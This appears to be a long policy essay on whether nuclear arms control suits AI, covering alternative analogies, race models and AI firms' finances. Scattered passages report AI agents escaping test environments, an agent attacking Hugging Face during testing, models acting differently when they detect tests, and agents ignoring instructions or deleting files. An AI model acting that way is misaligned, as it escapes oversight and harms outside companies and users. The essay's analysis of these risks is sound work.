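Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, base much of their criticism on excludability, the degree to which others can be kept from obtaining a resource. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such resource. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can do more with the same hardware. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states will also have less need of the restricted chips.

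Fissile materials are also easier to detect. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that they have distinctive, measurable signatures, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from tiny traces. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949, though some American officials still needed persuading that their monopoly was over. A superintelligent system would release no such particles, so a rival government might not learn that it existed. Its own developers might also take a while to recognise what they had.

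Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. This claim has held up less well than their point about physical traces, which doesn't depend on it. AI agents have since escaped from tests and broken into companies, which is evidence of a hazard, though far from evidence of mass death.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude bomb transforms its position, whereas AI gives an advantage in proportion to how good it is. This is mostly right, but it overstates the contrast. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, and ever better missiles and submarines to carry them, which would have been pointless if the first bomb had delivered all the value. Steady progress in AI can also have sudden effects, as when OpenAI's models went from never breaking into the British government's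 hardest test network to always doing so. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might give its builder a lasting lead, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

### The line between peaceful and harmful uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn think nuclear technology still matters in world politics mainly because of weapons. AI, by contrast, already has uses in almost every trade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point by comparing AI with industrialisation. Factories made machine guns and poison gas as well as tractors and cheap cloth, and governments mostly restricted particular products and practices while leaving industry as a whole in private hands. If AI is similar, it makes sense to ban or license dangerous uses without restricting the underlying technology.

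Unlike a tractor or other industrial machine, an AI system can be turned to a dangerous purpose with a typed request. The same system that helps a chemist find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. Klyman and Piliero treat this as a central difference from nuclear technology too. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so the United States has been able to make nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries while trying to keep them from producing those materials. Klyman and Piliero find no setting or component that similarly separates harmless AI from harmful AI.

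Röhrlich, a historian, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology rather than finding it in the technology itself. Most proliferation crises have been arguments about where that line lies. Uranium enrichment shows why the line is hard to draw on technical grounds. Most reactor fuel is 3–5% uranium-235 and weapons use about 90%, but the same centrifuges can make both, and reaching reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In 1974 India set off a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion.

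But nuclear negotiators at least had something to measure. Once they had agreed that uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, an inspector could test a sample against that limit. Negotiators on AI could draw a line at an amount of compute or a test score, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a test score depends on how hard the testers try. Röhrlich is right that the nuclear line was partly a human invention, but it would be harder to invent a good one for AI.

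### Guarded weapons and products on sale

Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, compares how nuclear weapons and AI are controlled. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals one or fires one by accident. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Gibbons gives them some credit for caution, since Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organisations so that they could repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced model. Even so, the July break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of surety.

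Unlike the objection about fissile material, this one concerns something a government can change. A law can't make a software file hard to copy, but it can forbid a company to sell a model. If advanced models are as dangerous as their makers say, the contrast with nuclear weapons is an argument for guarding them better, which is how Gibbons uses it. Guarding a model is no longer possible once a company has published its weights, because the company can't recall the copies.

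Gibbons sees a closer resemblance in who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can have nearly as much freedom to release a model. The effects differ, since a launch kills within the hour and a release does harm only through what people, or the model, do afterwards. The checks differ too, since voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while a chief executive answers to investors.

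### How well did nuclear controls work?

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the nuclear half of the analogy. It appeared in Russian as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"). The critique grants that the record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons looks impressive. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. But it argues that treaties had little to do with why many states stopped. South Korea and Taiwan gave up under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. The article attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck, since a Soviet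 submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis.

Afina and Lewis also reject the nuclear model, but they call the inspectors' record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. This disagreement matters for AI. Nuclear controls may have worked because fissile material is scarce and traceable, which AI is not. If they instead worked because superpowers pressured weaker states, Washington and Beijing could perhaps do the same for AI, provided they agreed with each other.

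The *Foreign Affairs* article also stresses that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action, and says the recent escapes from test environments are unlikely to create lasting pressure. Röhrlich thinks the story of a shocked world agreeing to stop the bomb is too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they couldn't prevent the bomb's spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. An arms race followed Hiroshima, as did proposals for control, so a disaster evidently isn't enough to produce good rules. Biology offers partial evidence on whether governments can produce them without a disaster.

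### One inference that works and one that fails

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study is among the 43 that Hatz reviews, draws a lesson for AI companies from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Staff could carry away the project's essential knowledge in their heads and papers, and a rival state badly wanted it, so the United States could not count on a long head start despite its security measures. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy. AI companies also hold knowledge that rivals want and that staff can carry away. Ord concludes that they shouldn't put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI and rely on secrecy to give them time for it.

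This inference holds, and the differences between the technologies strengthen it. Soviet scientists who had the bomb's design still needed reactors and separation plants, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product. Rivals may not need to steal a model, since open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. The conclusion could still fail if a leading company's AI sped up its own research so much that a lead of a few months kept growing. Nuclear history is no guide to whether that will happen, because nuclear weapons can't do the research needed to improve them.

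Controlling chips would not keep AI in a few hands the way controlling fissile material helped keep nuclear weapons to a few states. Both technologies need a scarce input, but every additional bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. Training an AI model takes a great many chips, but copying it takes almost none. Klyman and Piliero add that people who have a copy can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training.

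Chip controls might still delay a rival or limit the scale of what it does, because running thousands of copies of an AI system at once takes a lot of hardware. Unlike controls on fissile material, however, they cannot keep someone who has the design from having the weapon.

### What a loose comparison is good for

Hatz replies to the critics that people can learn from nuclear history even if the two technologies are not much alike. According to the review, the comparison supplies concepts, warnings and policy ideas.

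The concepts, such as deterrence and stability between rivals, come mostly from Cold War strategy. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, wishes someone would do for AI what Henry Kissinger did for nuclear strategy in 1957, when he explained why a threat that risks Armageddon is hard to believe. A paper on international security from OpenAI suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War as a whole, when several new technologies forced governments to rethink their security over decades that involved harrowing close calls and a good deal of luck.

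Nuclear history's warnings for AI come largely from failures. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, so a treaty that froze one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same response. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, draw a different lesson, which is that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

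Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Scholars who propose something as drastic for AI can cite those discussions as a precedent for considering it.

Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but it supports the analogy less than it first appears to. Hatz also counts learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI as a valuable lesson. By that standard the comparison is useful whether or not it holds, so its usefulness is no reason to believe any particular conclusion drawn from it. Hatz also repeats a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars covered in the review, that the invention of the atomic bomb is a single case.

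Nuclear metaphors can also bring assumptions with them. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, begins with Oppenheimer's picture of the superpowers as two scorpions in a bottle, but argues that AI is closer to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other until one swerves. That comparison holds only if both drivers believe a crash would be a disaster for them. Some of the people racing to build AI believe this and others don't, and nobody can tell from the Cold War who is right.

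### Biological weapons and recombinant DNA

Most critics of the nuclear comparison propose a different one. Horowitz and Kahn suggest the bodies that oversee medicines, civil aviation and telecommunications, and Afina and Lewis add the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food. These comparisons have to meet the same standard as the nuclear one.

Biological weapons resemble AI in some ways that nuclear weapons don't. Pathogens copy themselves, vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much the same equipment, and an accidental leak may be impossible to reverse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the details became public only years later. This history suggests that an AI treaty without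 verification could also be broken in secret. Klyman and Piliero see more promise in the rules for risky laboratory work. They would have companies assess dangerous models in secure facilities before deployment, much as biologists must assess experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

AI differs from biological weapons in its usefulness. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers saw little military value in them, and no business depended on selling them. AI is valuable to nearly everyone, so states would be giving up far more. Training a frontier model is also easier to detect than making biological weapons, because it takes an enormous data centre, while a weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building.

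The Asilomar conference shows that scientists can limit their own research before a disaster happens. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller.

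So people can sometimes restrain a technology without first suffering a disaster like Hiroshima. But the biologists of 1975 were a fairly small community that relied mostly on public grants, so the funder could enforce the rules by withholding money. Berg warned in 2008 that this approach would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and agreed on 23 nonbinding principles.

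### Medicines, aviation and finance

Medicines are the closest match to AI in how poorly developers understand their own products. Companies often sell a drug without knowing exactly how it works, so regulators rely on trials that give it to progressively more people while doctors watch for harm. Afina and Lewis propose a similar staged launch for AI, with audits and risk assessments. Unlike drugs, however, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A drug also harms the people who take it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during testing. A regulator who controlled only the release of finished models would have had no say over that test.

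Aviation has the better system for learning from mistakes. Regulators certify each type of aircraft, and investigators publish what went wrong after a crash so that every airline can act on it. Some of the studies in Hatz's review apply this approach to AI, and one recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The comparison is weaker for responding to accidents. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, regulators grounded the fleet worldwide within days, but no one could recall an open-weight model once its weights have been released. Aviation safety also improved over decades of deadly but local accidents, so it would be a poor guide to a technology whose first major accident might cause much wider harm.

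The comparison with finance shows how parts that look safe separately can fail together, which the comparisons with aircraft and medicines do not. Before 2008, many banks had made similar bets and owed each other money, so losses spread quickly. If thousands of companies rely on the same few AI models, one flaw could appear in all of them on the same day. Bank regulators use stress tests and require banks to hold capital to absorb losses. This capital works as a safeguard because money can replace lost money, and a central bank can create more in an emergency. Nothing comparable would restore a hospital network or a water system that an AI had disabled.

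Klyman and Piliero also look to areas where rivals limited the use of a technology without trying to stop each other from owning it. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships kept their weapons but stopped manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, though by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. Such deals depend on knowing who did what, which is harder with AI agents than with warships that a captain can identify by sight. When an agent attacked Hugging Face, the company could not tell whose it was.

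### Electricity

People who think AI will change everything gradually usually compare it to electricity. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with broad uses take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century but saw most of the gains in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

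Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, objects to reflexively comparing AI to electrification or the Industrial Revolution. Chakravorti thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison because both technologies pose systemic risks and require coordination, and the early years of both involve brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Each comparison fits a different aspect of AI. Electricity is probably a good guide to how fast AI will change factories and hospitals, which have to reorganise before they benefit, but a bad guide to how fast attackers will use it.

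## How could competition make AI developers less careful?

Competition doesn't automatically make an industry reckless. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying is still very safe. AI could be different because a company that caused a catastrophe would pay for only a small part of the damage, and a company that slowed down to avoid one might lose its market to a rival that didn't. These problems often occur together, but either can exist alone. A monopolist would also avoid paying for most of the damage it caused, and companies that had to pay for all of theirs might still take risks to get ahead of their rivals.

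### Damage that the company doesn't pay for

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $10 billion, and the other $90 billion falls on everyone else.

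Now suppose that six months of extra testing would remove the danger but cost the company $30 billion in lost sales. The tests would be worthwhile for society because they would prevent $100 billion in expected harm. But they would save the company only $10 billion in expected losses, so its shareholders would do better if it skipped them. This can happen even if everyone involved has good intentions and estimates the risk correctly. The gap between society's expected harm and the company's expected loss also widens as the possible disaster grows. If the damage were $100 trillion, the expected harm would rise to $1 trillion, while the company's expected loss would stay at $10 billion.

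Even the $10 billion is a loss to the company only if someone makes it pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the attack on Hugging Face was at first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive, which makes them care even less about rare disasters. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has little more to lose from a lawsuit.

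Executives also have personal reasons for caution that the arithmetic leaves out. A disaster that killed millions might kill them and their families, and most of them presumably don't want to hurt anyone. But someone who stands to make a fortune may accept a small chance of dying, and would be imposing that risk on billions of others who have no say and get no share of the fortune.

### A race between two teams

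*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't reduce this risk, because only the first AI matters.

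Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. The trailing team has two options:

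- It can let the leader win. It then sees a rival's safe win with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can cut its precautions just enough to overtake. It then gets a safe win of its own with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is worth about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. So the safest level at which the leader can stay ahead is

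*s* = *D*/*e*

or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.4, it chooses 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. These differences come entirely from the dislike of losing, *e*, because the technology and the lead stay the same.

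The leader can't be safer because the trailing team would then overtake it. If the leader tried a level of 0.8 when *e* = 0.4, the trailing team could overtake with a level just under 0.6, which is worth about 0.6 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, so the trailing team would overtake. The leader has to come down to 0.5, where the trailing team gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to try. The leader therefore takes a large risk to keep the trailing team from trying, even though that team never wins.

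The model is very simple. It treats the race as a single event with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can recover from a bad year. It also assumes that every precaution reduces speed. The percentages therefore don't measure the real chance of disaster, but they show which factors to look for. If a rival succeeded safely, an AI company would lose money rather than lives, which suggests a fairly low *e*. It would be much higher if executives believed that their rival would misuse the technology.

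### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the danger when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and an upper limit. The larger the limit, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With an upper limit of 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
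|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

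Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions sharply. But they note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Their model doesn't include agreements, so it doesn't account for that harm.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different method and reach a similar conclusion about the number of rivals. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push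 AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Rationing computing power, such as by limiting chips, could make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing. If there are few enough firms, giving each of them more resources makes the outcome safer, because they have enough to pursue both speed and safety, but if there are too many, more resources make it more dangerous.

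### Three games and three kinds of advice

People who compare the AI race to the Cold War usually borrow one of three games. Kluth applies all of them to AI companies and to the United States and China. They differ in how a player does best to respond to its rival:

| Game | If the rival slows down | If the rival races | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Penalties that make racing a bad choice |
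| Stag hunt | Slow down | Race | Proof that the others are slowing down |
| Chicken | Race | Slow down | Keeping players from committing themselves to race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two developers would be better off if both slowed down, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore have a reason to break a promise to slow down, so the promise won't hold without enforcement. In a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, each wants to cooperate as long as the other does. An agreement then needs less enforcement than in a prisoner's dilemma, but more reassurance that the other will cooperate.

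In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and one can win by throwing away the steering wheel where the other can see it. An AI company could do something similar by taking on debts that it can repay only by staying ahead. That may frighten a rival into slowing down, but if both companies do it, neither can slow down without risking default.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI safety, models races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These pairings are sensible, but the same race can also change from one game into another.

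*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, shows how. Call the benefit of winning *W*, the size of the loss from a catastrophe *X*, and the chance that a winner's AI causes one *p*. Suppose that one player has stopped. The other gets nothing by stopping too, and gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pX* on average by building. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if

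*p* < *W* / (*W* + *X*)

The limit is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the limit and a stag hunt above it. In both games, a developer whose rival is going to build does better by building too, because the essay assumes that a second builder doesn't add to the danger. If a second builder did add to it, the race could become a game of chicken, or both developers might want to stop regardless of what the other did.

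Several scholars make a similar argument about states. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are close in the race and fear losing it more than they fear disaster, both keep racing. As they come to see loss of control as worse, the race can turn into a stag hunt, and eventually each would pause whatever the other did. In some cases, the leader pauses while the country behind keeps racing for a chance to overtake.

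These arguments show that racing isn't inevitable, but they don't show that the AI race is a stag hunt now. That depends on what each player believes about the danger. Two executives running similar companies could be playing different games if one puts the risk at one in a thousand and the other puts it at one in five. If neither could tell what the other believed, they would still need a way to check on each other.

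### Would companies stop if they could watch each other?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what conditions would lead such firms to stop.

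In one model, two firms keep advancing AI until each chooses to stop for good. All the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. They can still sell what they have already built. While the risk is low compared with the profits from progress, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if its rival does. Firms that start out as pure competitors can therefore later share an interest in stopping together.

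Rivalry still takes firms further than they would otherwise go. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms with no rivalry would stop when the rate of danger reached 0.3 on the model's scale. With moderate rivalry, both continue until it reaches 0.8. They don't go past that point if each can immediately see the other stop, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

If each firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would lose ground before its rival noticed. When each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium, or stable combination of strategies, ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or never, and faster detection can make things worse for a while because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

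Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually helps. The results don't really conflict, because they concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how hard they need to race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped, in which case they can stop too. A company that published its test scores but hid its training runs would give rivals the information that speeds them up without the information that might slow them down.

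### How much does each cause matter?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the race from the effect of the externality (the risk each lab imposes on others). The paper models three AI labs that divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. It covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to suit all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%, because they have time to learn more about safety before each new level of capability.

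Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. Ending the contest for commercial leadership first, while each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. The contest's share depends on the order of removal, and it averages 65% over both orders. That average falls to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from real-world measurements. Gan set the contest's strength so that labs in the model would use half of their compute for capability research. The model's other motives were far too weak to explain that much, so the contest had to account for the rest. The "externality" covers only the danger that each lab creates for other labs, not the danger to the public. The calculation is therefore better at showing how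 the two causes interact than at showing which is larger in practice.

Gan's comparison of remedies is more useful. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the usual share, would cut the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would still be moving fast. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about a firm that acts alone. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and they may all be better off.

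### How safer technology can raise the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that making AI safer can backfire when developers are racing. In their model, two rivals are learning about a risky technology. At any time, each can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the powerful version improves a rival's chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both.

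In one example, the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it. If the powerful version's chance is above about 20%, there is a stable outcome in which both rivals avoid it and use the weaker version once the one that is behind has caught up. If researchers reduce the powerful version's chance of disaster to below about 17%, both rivals use it as soon as they can. This makes the race as a whole more dangerous, even though the technology is safer. Safety researchers call this risk compensation, and the usual comparison is with drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

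Stafford and colleagues wrote about states, but their argument also applies to companies. A company might hold back an AI agent because it sometimes ignores instructions, then release it to millions of people once a partial fix makes it seem tolerable. Safety research can still reduce the total risk. Large enough improvements always do, and small ones help when rivals are already using the most dangerous version, because they can't respond by switching to something worse. Safety research therefore reduces risk more reliably when competition is intense than when it is mild.

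*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. When rivals are very hostile and the trailing developer is fairly capable, the trailing developer will gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader always reduces safety just enough to make such a gamble pointless. The leader in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can't rely on this, because the trailing developer gets repeated chances.

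### An experiment with simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of ending it.

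The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied shared it. But the winner, or any player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had always chosen it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

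The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than players facing 60%, and an earlier test of how much risk people like to take did not predict who would play unsafely. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was imitation. If the opponent had just played unsafely, the odds that a player would do so next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, at least when the race was level and the player had just played safely.

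The finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safely, those who were ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play than those who were behind. But the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the pattern did not hold for players who had just played unsafely. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their analysis doesn't show that one move caused the next.

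The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a reckless rival, but weak evidence about the rest of the theory. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The unsafe choice also paid more in every round, so even someone with no interest in the race had a reason to pick it. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people outside the race.

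### Could companies race to the top?

Customers may pay for safety, but in all these models it only slows a company down or costs it money. A bank won't buy an AI agent that leaks its clients' records, and a hospital won't keep one that invents test results. If buyers choose the safest product, other developers have to match it, and competition makes the whole industry more careful. Anthropic's executives have often called this a "race to the top".

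*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some support to the idea that competition could make AI developers less careful. It analyses a theoretical market in which one company supplies an AI model to several others, which use it to build competing products. Competition generally makes the product makers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates for others. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, because other businesses build on their models, although they also sell directly to the public.

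Competition rewards precautions that protect a company's customers, but not those that protect only other people. Suppose a precaution adds $100 a year to the cost of serving each customer and prevents $150 of expected damage. If the customer would suffer the damage, paying $100 to avoid it makes sense, and a company that offers the precaution can take business from one that doesn't. If strangers would suffer the damage, the precaution just makes the product $100 more expensive for the customer, and the company that leaves it out wins the customers, even though society would still gain $50 per customer from the precaution.

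Some precautions make a product worse for the people who buy it. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses protects millions of people who will never use it, but it annoys biologists with legitimate questions. Their employers may prefer a competitor's model that answers.

Customers also have to be able to tell which models are safer before they can reward the companies that make them. They can find out within weeks that an agent deletes files or makes up legal cases. But a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a one in a million chance will probably both work perfectly for years, so even a customer who cared a great deal about the difference wouldn't know which to choose.

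Customers' interests do overlap somewhat with those of strangers, though. No business wants its AI agent to break into another company, if only because of the lawsuits and embarrassment. The methods that keep an office agent to its instructions may also make it less likely to do something terrible. So buyers probably push companies to fix misalignment that shows up often and early. They have much less influence over behaviour that appears only in more powerful systems, or only when a model can tell that nobody is watching. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety can be profitable if customers demand it or companies fear regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

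Companies can also have a shared reputation to protect. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies realised that another accident anywhere could shut down their whole industry. Within a year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and reports the results to their chief executives. A disaster at one AI company could threaten the others in a similar way. However, most of those electricity companies were local monopolies. One that closed a reactor for repairs had to buy power elsewhere, but its customers couldn't leave for a rival whose reactors were still running.

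## What have AI companies done when safety conflicted with speed?

Models of AI races predict that developers under pressure will cut precautions, but they don't measure how often real companies do. Companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, which is mixed. Much of it comes from the companies' own documents, and it mostly covers what they chose to publish or what others caught.

### Losses, targets and share sales

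OpenAI spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

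OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion. The figure at the end of November was the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, attributes much of the slowdown to the weak debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027. It is now trying to raise $20 billion from investors, after first seeking $30 billion or more at a higher valuation, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. Anthropic has already gone public, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering ever.

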